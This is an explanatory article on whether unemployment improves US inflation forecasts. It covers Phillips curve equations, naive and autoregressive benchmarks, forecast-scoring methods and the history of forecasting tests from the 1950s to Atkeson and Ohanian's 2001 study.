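# The Phillips curve as an inflation forecasting tool: does unemployment help predict inflation?

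## How unemployment enters an inflation forecast and how forecasts are scored

The Phillips curve is the tendency of inflation to rise when unemployment is low and fall when unemployment is high. It is named after the economist A. W. Phillips, who found in 1958 that British wages had risen faster when unemployment was lower, using data from 1861 to 1957. *The Magic's Gone* (Clement, 2001) gives the usual explanation, which is that employers who are short of workers offer higher pay, and this raises prices by increasing firms' costs and households' spending. Economists extended the idea from wages to prices, and central banks have long used it to predict inflation a year or two ahead.

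Past inflation is already a useful guide to future inflation, however, because inflation tends to persist. A year of 3% inflation is more likely to be followed by another year near 3% than by a year of 8%. The forecaster therefore needs to know whether unemployment adds anything to a model that already includes past inflation, which is a narrower question than whether the Phillips curve exists. Answering it requires two equations that differ only in their unemployment term, and a way to score their forecasts for years that weren't used to estimate them.

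### Inflation and unemployment as forecasters measure them

Inflation is the percentage rise in a price index, usually over twelve months or four quarters. The best-known American index is the consumer price index (CPI), which the federal Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) compiles from the prices of a representative basket of consumer goods and services. BLS sorts the basket into more than 200 categories, according to its *Consumer Price Index Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*.

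A different agency, the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), publishes the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) price index, which also covers consumer spending. The Federal Reserve watches it closely, as BEA's *Quick Guide* (2021) notes. The CPI's weights come mainly from surveys of households and the PCE index's weights mainly from surveys of businesses, according to *Comparison of the Personal Consumption Expenditures (PCE) Price Index*. The CPI formula also holds the basket fixed for a time, while the PCE formula allows for consumers switching to goods that have become relatively cheap. McCully, Moyer and Stewart, in *A Reconciliation between the Consumer Price Index and the Personal Consumption Expenditures*, found a gap of 0.4 percentage points between the two inflation rates from early 2002 to mid-2007 and attributed almost half of it to the formulas.

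The GDP deflator is broader. It covers the goods and services that the United States produces, including those that businesses, governments and foreigners buy, but excludes imports. BEA points out that a rise in import prices therefore does not directly raise the deflator. More expensive imported petrol, by contrast, raises the CPI immediately. Each consumer index also has a "core" version, which excludes food and energy because their prices swing so much.

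Inflation is harder to forecast on some price indexes than on others. In *Forecasting Inflation*, Stock and Watson (1999) simulated twelve-month forecasts for 1970 to 1996 and found that the typical error was about a quarter smaller for PCE inflation than for CPI inflation. Two studies can therefore disagree about the Phillips curve partly because they forecast different indexes.

The unemployment rate is the percentage of the labor force that is unemployed. The labor force is everyone aged 16 or over who has a job or counts as unemployed. Under the definitions in BLS's *Concepts and Definitions (CPS)*, people count as unemployed if they had no job in the survey week, were available for work, and had actively looked for a job at least once in the previous four weeks. People on temporary layoff who expect to be recalled count even if they haven't looked. People who want a job but have stopped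 looking are not counted in the labor force, which is one reason some forecasters prefer other measures of slack (unused capacity in the economy).

To predict from the unemployment rate whether inflation will rise or fall, a forecaster needs to compare it with the NAIRU (non-accelerating inflation rate of unemployment), the unemployment rate at which inflation holds steady. The unemployment gap is the unemployment rate minus the NAIRU, so a negative gap means a tight labor market and upward pressure on inflation. Economists cannot observe the NAIRU and have to infer it from past inflation and unemployment, with wide margins of error.

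### From the naive forecast to a Phillips curve forecast

The simplest forecast uses no unemployment data and no estimation:

*inflation over the next four quarters = inflation over the past four quarters*

Economists call this the naive forecast. In 2001, Atkeson and Ohanian's *Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?* made it the benchmark to beat. The CPI in September 2026 was 3.7% higher than a year earlier (EconoTimes, *US consumer prices rise 0.4% in October from prior month*, 2026), so the naive forecast for the year to September 2027 was 3.7%. The same calculation could not be made for October 2026, because the 2025 government shutdown had interrupted price collection and BLS had no October 2025 figure from which to calculate a twelve-month rate (Cameron, *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms*, 2026).

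An autoregressive (AR) model also uses past inflation alone, but lets the data determine how much weight recent movements deserve. Stock and Watson (2008), in *Phillips Curve Inflation Forecasts*, a survey of fifteen years of forecasting tests, write it in terms of changes. With πₜ for inflation in quarter *t* at an annual rate, and Δπₜ for its change from the quarter before, the model is:

*average inflation over the next four quarters − πₜ = a + c₀Δπₜ + c₁Δπₜ₋₁ + … + error*

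The *c* coefficients describe how inflation usually behaves after a jump. Suppose inflation has just risen from 3% to 5%, *a* is zero, *c₀* is −0.4, and the earlier changes are all zero. The model then predicts a change of −0.4 × 2 = −0.8 points, which reverses part of the jump and puts average inflation over the coming year at 4.2%. Stock and Watson choose how many past changes to include using a statistical criterion that weighs closeness of fit against the number of coefficients.

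Because the left-hand side is the change in inflation, the forecast starts from the current inflation rate, and nothing in the equation pulls inflation back to a fixed long-run average such as 2%. Assuming no such pull was standard for American data in the decades when most of this work began, and it considerably affected how the equations performed later.

A Phillips curve forecast is the same equation with one more term:

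*average inflation over the next four quarters − πₜ = a + c₀Δπₜ + c₁Δπₜ₋₁ + … + b·uₜ + error*

Here *uₜ* is the current unemployment rate and *b* is the slope, the percentage-point change in predicted inflation when unemployment is one point higher. The Phillips curve implies that *b* is negative. Many studies also include several past values of unemployment, and the slope is then the sum of the unemployment coefficients. Robert Gordon's triangle model also adds variables for supply shocks, such as energy prices.

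This equation implies a NAIRU. Suppose inflation has been steady, so all past changes are zero. The predicted change is then *a + b·u*, which equals zero when *u = −a/b*. That unemployment rate is the NAIRU. Substituting it back turns *a + b·u* into *b × (u − NAIRU)*, the slope times the unemployment gap. A forecaster can therefore estimate *a* and *b* by ordinary regression without specifying a NAIRU, but constant *a* and *b* imply a constant NAIRU, as Stock and Watson observed in their 1999 paper.

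Suppose inflation has run at a steady 3%, unemployment is 5%, and the regression has produced *a* = 3.0 and *b* = −0.5. The NAIRU is 3.0/0.5 = 6%, so the unemployment gap is −1 percentage point. The predicted change in inflation is −0.5 × −1 = +0.5 percentage points, which gives a Phillips curve forecast of 3.5%, compared with a naive forecast of 3%. The half-point difference is unemployment's entire contribution. Including unemployment makes the forecast more accurate if inflation turns out to be 3.4%, but less accurate if it turns out to be 3.1%.

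These numbers are close to real ones. Staiger, Stock and Watson (1997), in *The NAIRU, Unemployment and Monetary Policy*, plotted the yearly change in American inflation against the previous year's unemployment rate for 1962 to 1995 and fitted the line

*change in inflation = 2.73 − 0.44 × unemployment rate*

which puts the NAIRU at 2.73/0.44, or 6.2%. The relationship is easy to see in the data: inflation rose in six of the seven years that had unemployment below 5%. It is also loose. Forecasts from the line commonly missed by more than a percentage point, whereas moving unemployment by a full point shifts the prediction by only 0.44. For 1960 to 1983 alone, the line that Clement describes from Atkeson and Ohanian's work is a little steeper, with no predicted change at 6% unemployment and a rise of 0.6 points at 5%.

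The choice of benchmark affects what a study's result means. Comparing the Phillips curve equation with the AR model isolates the unemployment term, because nothing else differs. If the equation loses to the naive forecast, however, the cause could be that unemployment is useless or that the equation's estimated coefficients on past inflation do worse than the naive rule. The cause may not matter much to a central bank that wants the most accurate forecast, but it matters to anyone who wants to know whether unemployment helps predict inflation. Later studies add more flexible univariate benchmarks, including the UC-SV model, which separates a drifting trend in inflation from temporary noise.

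### Replaying history

Regression fits a line as closely as possible to a set of observations, so the line's closeness to those observations (its in-sample fit) overstates how well it predicts. Adding a variable can never worsen that fit, even if the variable is random numbers. A forecaster needs to know how well the equation predicts future inflation.

Economists approximate this with a pseudo out-of-sample test, in which the model at each past date uses only observations up to that date. In their 1999 paper, Stock and Watson forecast inflation from January 1980 to January 1981 by choosing the number of lags and estimating every coefficient on data through January 1980. They recorded the forecast, added the figures for February 1980, estimated everything again, and forecast inflation to February 1981. They repeated this month by month from 1970 to 1996, which gave them a long series of errors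 for each model. The coefficients are estimated from pairs of unemployment in one month and inflation over the next year, so the newest complete pair at any date began a year earlier. In January 1980, that pair began in January 1979.

The same paper shows how misleading in-sample fit can be. Variables for food and energy prices and for President Nixon's price controls were statistically significant in the whole sample but made the forecasts worse in the replay. For much of the period there was too little data to estimate their coefficients well, and a badly estimated coefficient adds error to every forecast that uses it. Stock and Watson's later survey reports a more general finding by Stephen Cecchetti, who in 1995 compared 18 predictors of inflation and found almost no relation between how well a predictor fitted the past and how well it forecast.

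Researchers running a replay must also decide how much past data to use. Recursive estimation keeps the starting date fixed, so the sample grows with each new observation. Rolling estimation drops the oldest observation whenever it adds a new one, so the sample stays the same length. Stock and Watson's survey uses both, with recursive samples that mostly begin in 1953 and rolling windows of ten years. Recursive estimates are steadier because they use more data, but rolling estimates adapt faster if the economy has changed.

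The choice can change the forecast substantially. Lansing (2002), in *Can the Phillips Curve Help Forecast Inflation?*, estimated the slope on successive 15-year windows of American data and got values from −1.17 to +0.05. In the example above, with the NAIRU kept at 6%, a slope of −1.17 gives a forecast of about 4.2%. A slope of +0.05 gives just under 3%, which is practically the same as the naive forecast, with a slight adjustment in the wrong direction.

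The equation can produce a forecast for the coming year in two ways. A direct forecast relates today's data straight to average inflation over the next four quarters, as the equations above do. An iterated forecast predicts next quarter's inflation, uses that prediction to forecast the following quarter, and repeats this to the end of the year. If the model contains unemployment, iteration also requires a forecast of unemployment for each quarter. Stock and Watson, for example, run the triangle model with separate autoregressive models for unemployment, food and energy prices, and import prices. An iterated Phillips curve forecast can therefore fail because the unemployment forecast was bad, even if the inflation equation was sound.

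Most replays use today's version of the historical data, but agencies revise many series for years after first publishing them. A stricter test uses real-time data, the figures as they stood on the day of the forecast. How much this matters depends on the series. BLS does not revise past CPI figures when its methods change, whereas the PCE index is subject to revision. Measures of slack that compare output with its trend are a bigger problem, because many methods of estimating the trend in 1980 use data from 1981 and after. A replay that used such a measure would give the model information that was not available at the time of the forecast. Stock and Watson avoid this by calculating trends from past data only.

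Hindsight can also enter through the choice of model. An economist in 1999 knew that oil prices had mattered in the 1970s and would think of including them in an equation for 1972, though a forecaster at the time had little reason to. No rule about estimation dates removes this advantage, which tends to favor more elaborate equations. Even so, the replay remains the standard design. *Latent Variable Phillips Curve* (2026) used it to compare models built from 3,968 randomly generated combinations of factors with traditional Phillips curves and univariate benchmarks, and deliberately did not select the best-performing combination along the way.

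### Conditional forecasts

Some studies make conditional forecasts, which use information a forecaster could not have had at the time. The researcher treats the later path of unemployment, or of other inputs, as known and calculates the inflation that the equation implies. A 2000 study by Cecchetti, Rita Chu and Charles Steindel treated future employment as known, so Stock and Watson, who include the study in their survey, do not count it as a pseudo out-of-sample test.

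The exercise separates errors in the equation from errors in its inputs, which helps economists study how inflation works. But a forecaster in 2007 did not know that American unemployment would reach 10% in late 2009 and would have had to guess. An equation that tracks inflation closely when given the actual unemployment rate might therefore have been no help in 2007.

If an equation misses inflation even with the correct inputs, bad guesses about unemployment can't explain the error. *Misled by the Phillips Curve* (2023), from the advocacy group Employ America, made this argument against two Phillips curve models from 2022, reporting that both did poorly at explaining the recent course of inflation even with the actual values of their inputs. A good conditional forecast is less informative than a bad one, because it shows only that the equation would have been useful to someone who already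 knew what unemployment was going to do.

### Scoring the errors

At the end of a replay, each model has a list of errors, calculated as actual inflation minus forecast inflation. The usual summary is the root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the average squared error. It is in percentage points and gives the typical size of an error, with extra weight on large ones.

An RMSE means little by itself, because some periods are easier to forecast than others. In Stock and Watson's 1999 replay, the RMSE of the unemployment-based forecast was more than 40% lower in 1984–1996 than in 1970–1983. Inflation had become less volatile and simple forecasts had improved too, so the drop did not mean that unemployment had become a better predictor. Studies therefore report a relative RMSE, which is the model's RMSE divided by the benchmark's over the same dates. A value below 1 means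 the model was more accurate than the benchmark.

Four invented forecasts show how the measure works.

| Forecast | Naive error | Phillips curve error | Naive, squared | Phillips curve, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −0.6 | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 4 | −1.0 | −1.2 | 1.00 | 1.44 |
| Average of squares | | | 0.625 | 0.650 |
| RMSE | | | 0.791 | 0.806 |

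The relative RMSE is 0.806/0.791, or about 1.02, so the Phillips curve's RMSE is about 2% higher. Yet its forecast was closer to the truth in two cases out of four, and the average absolute error is exactly 0.75 for both methods. Its RMSE is higher because squaring gives its miss of 1.2 so much weight. Some papers leave out the square root and report relative mean squared errors, which makes differences look larger. For example, a relative mean squared error of 0.81 is a relative RMSE of 0.90.

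A ratio slightly above 1 is also weaker evidence against unemployment as a predictor than it looks. Unlike the AR model, the Phillips curve model has to estimate *b*. If the true value of *b* were zero, the estimate would still come out a little above or below zero, so the model with unemployment should have slightly larger forecast errors on average. Adding unemployment improves the forecasts only if the information it provides reduces the errors by more than estimating *b* increases them.

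The Diebold-Mariano test, which the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995, helps judge whether a 2% difference reflects more than luck. For each date, the researcher subtracts one method's squared error from the other's. If the two methods are equally accurate, these differences should average about zero. The test compares their average with its standard error, which measures how much the average would vary by chance. In the table, the differences (Phillips curve minus naive) are −0.09, +0.11, −0.36 and +0.44. Their average is 0.025, with a standard error of about 0.17 if the four forecasts are independent. Two equally accurate methods would routinely produce an average this far from zero.

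Year-ahead forecasts made every quarter are not independent, because the periods they cover overlap. A forecast from the first quarter of 2000 covers the four quarters to early 2001, and one from the second quarter covers three of those same quarters. If oil prices jump in late 2000, both forecasts miss, and the second miss is largely a repeat of the first. Fourteen years of quarterly forecasts therefore yield 56 errors but only about 14 separate years of evidence. Stock and Watson made this point about a 2006 study by Todd Clark and Michael McCracken, who used simulations to estimate how much relative RMSEs vary by chance. Clark and McCracken concluded that a stable Phillips curve could have produced much of the poor forecasting record of the 1990s and early 2000s.

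With only fourteen observations, luck can strongly affect the comparison. Suppose two methods are equally accurate and their errors are normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.9 because the same shocks affect both. The relative RMSE will still fall outside a range of roughly 0.77 to 1.3 about one time in twenty by chance. A Phillips curve with an RMSE 10% lower or higher than its benchmark's over such a period would be well within that range.

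The Diebold-Mariano test can allow for overlapping forecasts by estimating how strongly neighboring errors move together, but that estimate is unreliable in short samples. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017) showed in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* that the test's variance estimate is frequently negative at sample sizes common in practice. A true variance cannot be negative, so the standard test then produces no result. Evaluating forecasts over several decades provides more observations, but it also averages across periods in which inflation may have responded differently to unemployment.

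## The 1970s and early 1980s: the first curve fails and its replacement forecasts well

### From British wages to American prices

The original Phillips curve described wages, and its data ended before the First World War. Phillips (1958), in *The Relation between Unemployment and the Rate of Change of Money Wage*, took British figures for 1861 to 1913, sorted the years into six groups by unemployment rate, and averaged each group to cancel out the business cycle. With *u* for the unemployment rate, the curve he fitted to the averages was

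*annual wage growth (%) = 9.64 × u⁻¹·³⁹ − 0.90*

The curve is steep when unemployment is low and nearly flat when it is high. A fall in unemployment from 2% to 1% raises wage growth from 2.8% to 8.7%, but a fall from 5% to 4% raises it only from 0.1% to 0.5%. Phillips argued that the curve flattens because workers resist pay cuts even when jobs are scarce.

He then compared the curve with later years. Unemployment averaged 10.94% from 1925 to 1929. At that rate, the curve implies that wages fall by 0.56% a year, and they actually fell by 0.60%. The curve implied wage growth of 6.8% for 1955 and 8.0% for 1956, and wages actually grew by 6.9% and 7.9%.

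These matches are impressive for a curve fitted to data more than forty years old, but they overstate its value as a forecasting tool, and Phillips himself called his conclusions tentative. His comparisons were conditional forecasts, because he used the unemployment rates that actually occurred. After seeing that the postwar points formed a loop around the curve, he removed the loop by relating wages to unemployment seven months earlier. He also treated some years as exceptions. In 1951, for example, wages rose by 10.5% when the curve implied 5.2%, and he attributed the difference to soaring import prices.

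Phillips subtracted productivity growth from wage growth to estimate inflation. If output per worker grows by 2% a year, firms can raise wages by 2% without raising their costs per unit. Using that growth rate, he calculated that prices would be stable with unemployment a little under 2.5%.

Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow drew a curve relating American inflation to unemployment in a 1960 paper. Hoover (2014), in *The Genesis of Samuelson and Solow's Price-Inflation Phillips Curve*, shows how informally they worked. They plotted American wage growth against unemployment and saw "points all over the place", although the years after 1946 followed a fairly consistent pattern. They summarized that pattern by eye instead of running a regression, then subtracted 2.5% for productivity growth to draw the price curve. The curve offered policymakers a menu of choices, including 5.5% unemployment with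 no inflation and 3% unemployment with 4.5% inflation.

Historians disagree about whether Samuelson and Solow meant the menu to last. The two economists warned that the curve could shift, and Forder, in *Economists on Samuelson and Solow on the Phillips curve*, disputes the common claim that they presented it as stable and exploitable. Gordon (2008), in *The History of the Phillips Curve*, agrees with critics who fault them for suggesting a long-run trade-off. Either way, the curve provided a simple forecasting rule that matched each unemployment rate to an inflation rate and did not use past inflation.

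### Friedman and Phelps make the curve move

Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps argued separately in the late 1960s that no such rule could last. In Friedman's version, rising demand leads firms to raise wages, but they raise prices by more. Workers notice the higher wages first, so they think their real pay has risen and more of them take jobs. Unemployment falls below its natural rate, the rate at which people's inflation expectations are correct. Once workers notice the higher prices, they demand higher wages and unemployment returns to its natural rate, but inflation is now higher and everyone expects it. A government could therefore keep unemployment below its natural rate only by repeatedly producing more inflation than people expected.

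Gordon, like many critics, found the story about fooled workers implausible, since they see prices whenever they shop. But a forecaster can use the conclusion without the story:

*inflation = expected inflation + b × (unemployment rate − natural rate)*

If people expect last year's inflation to continue, this becomes the NAIRU equation from the previous section, in which unemployment predicts the change in inflation. Suppose the natural rate is 6%, *b* is −0.5, inflation starts at 1%, and the government holds unemployment at 4%. Inflation then rises to 2% in the first year, 3% in the second and 4% in the third. A fixed curve that was right in the first year would predict 2% every year, so its error would grow by one percentage point a year.

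American inflation in the 1960s behaved much like this example. Unemployment fell from 5.5% to 3.5%, and by Gordon's account inflation rose every year from 1963 to 1969. Economists using large statistical models of the economy underpredicted it year after year. Their equations included past inflation, but its coefficients summed to less than one. With a sum of 0.5 and a slope of −0.5, cutting unemployment by one point raises inflation by half a point at first and eventually by one point, whereas with a sum of one, inflation keeps rising for as long as unemployment stays at the lower level.

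As the economists added data from the late 1960s, their estimates of the sum rose gradually, reaching one by 1972. Thomas Sargent explained why the earlier estimates had misled them. The coefficient on past inflation reflects both how strongly expected inflation affects actual inflation and how much people rely on past inflation to form expectations. People have little reason to rely on past inflation when inflation tends to die out quickly. Gordon later estimated the sum at 0.40 for 1892–1929, 0.60 for 1929–1953 and 1.06 for 1954–1980.

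### The failure of the 1970s and the dispute over its cause

In late 1963 American unemployment was about 5.5%, and inflation that year was below 2%. In 1974 unemployment averaged 5.6% and consumer prices rose by about 11%, so a forecast based on the early 1960s would have been about nine percentage points too low. In 1975 prices rose by about 9% even though unemployment was 8.5%, higher than at any time in the 1960s. Clement reports that Atkeson and Ohanian found a clear negative relationship between unemployment and inflation for 1959 to 1969, but no such relationship for 1970 to 1999.

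Rising expectations could explain why inflation was higher at every unemployment rate, but not so easily why it surged just before unemployment did. Over the 1970s as a whole, inflation and unemployment moved in the same direction, with inflation leading by about a year.

In *After Keynesian Macroeconomics* (1978), Robert Lucas and Thomas Sargent concluded that small repairs would not fix the models of the day. They recalled that models of the late 1960s had predicted that the United States could sustain 4% unemployment with 4% inflation. According to those models, the inflationary policies of the 1970s should have produced the lowest average unemployment since the 1940s. Unemployment instead reached its highest level since the 1930s, and Lucas and Sargent called the models' error "econometric failure on a grand scale".

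Their deeper objection was that the coefficients depend on policy. If a central bank that has long let inflation drift starts to fight it, people who understand the change will expect high inflation to fade. Past inflation will then have less influence on current inflation, and an equation estimated under the old policy will predict too high a rate. Economists call this the Lucas critique. Lucas and Sargent also objected to the common assumption that expected inflation is an average of past rates with weights that add up to one, because no economic principle implies it.

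They were mainly concerned with using models to choose policy, and they judged forecasting less harshly. They exempted very short-term forecasts from their criticism of the models' record, and accepted that a forecaster can extrapolate from statistical relationships without understanding what causes them. For someone predicting inflation a year or two ahead, the danger they identified was a change of policy, and the Federal Reserve changed policy drastically in 1979.

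Many Keynesian economists kept the Phillips curve and added supply shocks to it. According to Francesco Sergi's study of their responses to the Lucas critique, they argued that their models' parameters had stayed stable and that supply shocks were a simpler way to explain the 1970s. In the theory, which Gordon and Phelps developed independently, the price of oil rises and households and firms cannot quickly use much less of it, so they have less to spend on everything else. If other prices and wages were flexible, they would fall in response. Because they are sticky, overall inflation rises, and firms outside the oil industry sell less and cut jobs. Inflation and unemployment therefore rise together, even though higher unemployment by itself still pushes inflation down.

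### The triangle model, term by term

Gordon developed an equation with supply shocks in the late 1970s and published it in its lasting form in 1982. He called it the triangle model because inflation depends on inertia, demand and supply. Stock and Watson use the 1990 version, shown below, in their survey.

| Term | What enters the equation | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Past inflation | The previous 24 quarters, with coefficients that sum to one | Captures inertia |
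| Unemployment | The current rate and the previous four quarters | Captures demand, including whether unemployment is rising or falling |
| Food and energy prices | PCE inflation minus core PCE inflation, for the current and previous four quarters | Separates food and oil shocks from demand |
| Import prices | Import price inflation minus GDP deflator inflation, for the previous four quarters | Captures the effects of exchange rates and foreign costs |
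| Nixon price controls | Two dummy variables, which are switched on in certain quarters and zero in all others | Accounts for the controls of 1971–1974 and the rebound when they ended |

The 24 quarterly lags cover six years. Estimating a separate coefficient for each lag would be very imprecise, so the model uses the same coefficient for all four lags within a year. That leaves six values, and only five have to be estimated because the 24 coefficients must sum to one.

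The coefficients on past inflation sum to one, as in the previous section's equations, so nothing pulls inflation back to a fixed average. Gordon attributed the long lags to contracts that fix prices and wages for long periods, and to the time higher costs take to pass from raw materials to finished goods. Inflation can therefore be slow to change even if everyone forecasts it well. This partly answers Lucas and Sargent, since the lags no longer have to represent expectations alone. But it does not show that the coefficients must sum to one, and Gordon's own estimates of the sum for the years before 1954 were far lower.

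When the equation includes several quarters of unemployment, its forecast depends on whether unemployment is rising or falling as well as on its level. Suppose the coefficient is −0.6 on current unemployment and +0.2 on the previous quarter's. A steady rate of 6% contributes −2.4 points to predicted inflation (the constant in the equation offsets most of this), but 6% after a fall from 7% contributes −2.2. Predicted inflation is therefore 0.2 points higher after the fall. Phillips had seen the same pattern in British wages, which rose faster at a given unemployment rate when unemployment was falling than when it was rising.

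The supply terms also keep the estimated slope from being biased toward zero by the mid-1970s, when unemployment and inflation were both high. The food and energy variable is overall PCE inflation minus core inflation. If overall inflation is 9% and core inflation is 6%, the variable is 3 and can account for part of the inflation. It is zero when food and energy prices rise at the same rate as other prices.

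The dummy variables similarly account for the price controls, which held inflation down from 1971 to 1973 and added to it in 1974 and 1975 as firms raised prices to catch up. They help an economist estimate the other coefficients on data from those years, but they add nothing to a forecast for a period without controls. Nor could a forecaster in 1972 have estimated how much inflation would rebound.

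### Forecasts for 1977 to 1984

In an early test of the repaired equation, David Stockton and James Glassman (1987) compared Phillips curve models with monetarist models, which predict inflation from the growth of the money supply, and with models that assumed rational expectations and fully flexible prices. Their paper, *An Evaluation of the Forecast Performance of Alternative Models of Inflation*, simulated inflation over intervals between 1977 and 1984.

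Their main Phillips curve model was close to Gordon's, but it used 16 lags of inflation and measured slack by the output gap, the difference between actual output and an estimate of what the economy could sustain. Stock and Watson calculated from the published results that, for forecasts eight quarters ahead, its RMSE was 0.80 times that of an AR model with four lags. The monetarist models all did worse than the AR model, in some cases much worse.

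The gain over the AR model is large by the standards of inflation forecasting, but it rests on little independent evidence, because eight years contain only four separate two-year periods. The output gap was also an official series, and officials had badly misjudged slack in the 1970s, so a forecaster at the time might have had less accurate figures. Stockton and Glassman found the results "somewhat discouraging" for all three theories. Accuracy often varied more among models of the same theory than between theories. Over the whole period, the Phillips curve rarely did worse than its rivals, but Stockton and Glassman reported a substantial advantage only for 1981 to 1984.

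In those years the Federal Reserve, led by Paul Volcker from 1979, raised interest rates sharply to bring inflation down. Unemployment rose from about 6% in 1979 to 10.8% in late 1982, and PCE inflation fell from nearly 10% in 1981 to about 3% in 1983 and 1984. In Stock and Watson's replay, both the triangle model and a simpler equation with only past inflation and unemployment had their greatest success in forecasting the fall in inflation that followed the rise in unemployment. The simpler equation also beat the AR model without data on oil or imports, so unemployment itself must have carried useful information.

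The supply terms still affected how fast inflation fell. The sacrifice ratio is the total output lost during a disinflation, as a percentage of one year's output, divided by the number of percentage points by which inflation falls. Some forecasts made in 1980 and 1981 put the ratio as high as 10, which would mean losing 70% of a year's output to reduce inflation by seven points. The actual ratio was between 3.5 and 4.5. Gordon and Stephen King had predicted 3.0 to 3.5 in 1982, while inflation was still falling. Their forecast was a little too optimistic but far closer than the pessimistic ones, which also came from Phillips curves, with a heavy emphasis on rigid wages.

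Gordon attributes the difference mainly to falling energy prices and a stronger dollar, which made imports cheaper. He and King had combined the triangle equation with equations in which monetary policy affected both oil prices and the exchange rate. He also accepts that the Federal Reserve's new credibility played a major role, as Lucas and Sargent's approach would suggest. The accurate forecast therefore doesn't settle why inflation fell so fast.

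During the disinflation, the AR model and the simple unemployment equation extrapolated the fall in inflation too far, but the triangle model did not. A likely reason is that the triangle model averages inflation over six years, whereas the other two start from the latest quarter's rate.

The triangle model's supply terms were less useful in 1986, when the price of oil collapsed. The model at first failed to predict the resulting fall in inflation, then predicted that it would last longer than it did. In their replay, Stock and Watson forecast food and energy prices from those prices' own past values, so they could not anticipate the collapse. Once the lower prices had entered the data, they kept lowering the forecasts through the lagged terms.

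### How much one disinflation contributed

In 1988, Yash Mehra of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond published a test that separates years of rising inflation from years of falling inflation. *The Forecast Performance of Alternative Models of Inflation* compares a Phillips curve with several money-based models, using 37 overlapping two-year forecasts for 1977 to 1987. The most successful money-based model predicted inflation from growth in M2, a broad measure of money that includes savings deposits, after allowing for changes in how much money people wanted to hold.

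| Forecasts made from data ending in | Inflation | Phillips curve RMSE | M2 model RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1976 to third quarter of 1980 | Mostly rising | 3.77 | 1.35 |
| Late 1980 to end of 1985 | Mostly falling | 1.28 | 1.79 |

The Phillips curve missed the sharp acceleration in inflation from 1977 to 1979 and then predicted the disinflation reasonably well, so its apparent accuracy depends heavily on the period tested. Mehra's forecasts used the actual later figures for total spending and for food and energy prices, so bad guesses about those inputs can't explain the early misses.

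The predictive value of unemployment is also unusually easy to detect in a recession as deep as that of 1982. Unemployment averaged 9.7% that year, and the line that Staiger, Stock and Watson fitted to 1962–1995 data predicts that inflation would fall by 1.5 points over the following year. At 5.5% unemployment, the same line predicts a rise of only 0.3 points, which is well within ordinary forecast error. In several years of the early 1980s, the unemployment term made a large difference to the forecast and had the right sign.

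One disinflation explains only part of this record. The Phillips curve also beat a simple AR model over Mehra's full period. When he reran the test using only past values of the main inputs, its RMSE was 2.86, against 3.93 for the AR model, a relative RMSE of 0.73, although these forecasts were still conditional. In Stock and Watson's replay, both the triangle model and the simpler unemployment equation beat the AR model almost continuously from 1965 to 1990, with 1986 as the main exception. In their earlier study, the relative RMSE with unemployment as the predictor was 0.89 for 1970 to 1983. The AR model also forecast the accelerations poorly, so a Phillips curve could make large errors in the late 1970s and still be more accurate.

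*The Phillips Curve Now and Then* (Gordon, 1990) reported that the triangle model's estimates from a decade earlier had also correctly implied that inflation would start to rise when unemployment fell below 6% in 1987. This was a smaller test than the disinflation, and Gordon was judging his own model, but the prediction depended on unemployment at a time without a deep recession. Stock and Watson found that the advantage over the AR model was already smaller in the second half of the 1980s than in the 1970s and early 1980s.

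## 1984 to 1999: the naive forecast matches or beats the Phillips curve

Economists kept trusting the Phillips curve after its forecasting advantage had begun to shrink. In 1997 Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, wrote that it had "worked amazingly well for decades", as the historian Stephen Mihm recounts. In 2001 Atkeson and Ohanian reported that, over the previous fifteen years, economists could have predicted American inflation at least as well as with the Phillips curve by assuming that next year's rate would equal last year's.

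Signs of trouble had appeared earlier. The first that Stock and Watson mention in their survey is a little-read 1994 working paper by Jaditz and Sayers, who forecast inflation one month ahead for 1986 to 1991 from industrial production, producer prices and a short-term interest rate. One of their two models had an RMSE only 1.5% lower than a simple AR model's, and the other did worse.

### A warning in the CPI forecasts

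Stock and Watson's 1999 study was a clearer warning because it tested the same equations before and after the end of 1983. For CPI inflation, adding unemployment to an AR model reduced the RMSE by 11% in the earlier period and raised it by 1% in the later one. For PCE inflation, adding unemployment did not become less useful. The table converts the study's mean squared errors into RMSEs relative to the AR model's.

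| Inflation measure and period | With unemployment | With the activity index |
|---|---|---|
| CPI, 1970–1983 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| CPI, 1984–1996 | 1.01 | 0.94 |
| PCE, 1970–1983 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| PCE, 1984–1996 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

The figure of 1.01 has a standard error of about 0.08, so unemployment could have helped or hurt the later CPI forecasts by several percent. Unemployment still compared well with other predictors. In a ranking of 71 indicators that Stock and Watson cite from their work with Staiger, it came seventh for 1975–1984 and tenth for 1985–1993. Most of the other indicators, including interest rates and the money supply, did no better than past inflation alone.

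The activity index in the last column combines 61 monthly series on output, employment, sales, housing and orders. Stock and Watson calculated it as the first principal component of the series, the weighted average that captures as much of their common movement as possible, so oddities in any one series have little effect on it. The index tended to turn several months before unemployment did, and it forecast inflation more accurately than unemployment in all four comparisons. This suggests that slack could still help predict inflation after 1983, but that the unemployment rate measured it imperfectly.

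Stock and Watson concluded that the Phillips curve, broadly defined, had given the most accurate forecasts of all the models they tried. They also tested a forecast of no change in inflation, but its RMSE for the CPI in 1984–1996 was 56% higher than that of the unemployment forecast. However, their no-change forecast appears to have projected the latest month's inflation over the whole next year. Monthly inflation is very erratic. A price rise of 0.4% in one month is an annual rate of nearly 5%, while a rise of 0.1% is just over 1%. Atkeson and Ohanian instead projected the past year's inflation, which averages out much of this noise, and their no-change forecast was far harder to beat.

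### Atkeson and Ohanian's test

They chose the naive forecast, in a passage that Mihm quotes, "not because we think that it is the best forecast of inflation available" but as a minimum standard for a useful model. They then tested three kinds of Phillips curve against it for 1984 to 1999. The first was a textbook model:

*inflation over the next four quarters − inflation over the past four quarters = a + b × unemployment rate*

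Each forecast used the latest estimates of *a* and *b* at that date. If both are zero, the equation becomes the naive forecast. Any difference in accuracy therefore comes from the adjustment for unemployment, including the NAIRU that *a* and *b* imply.

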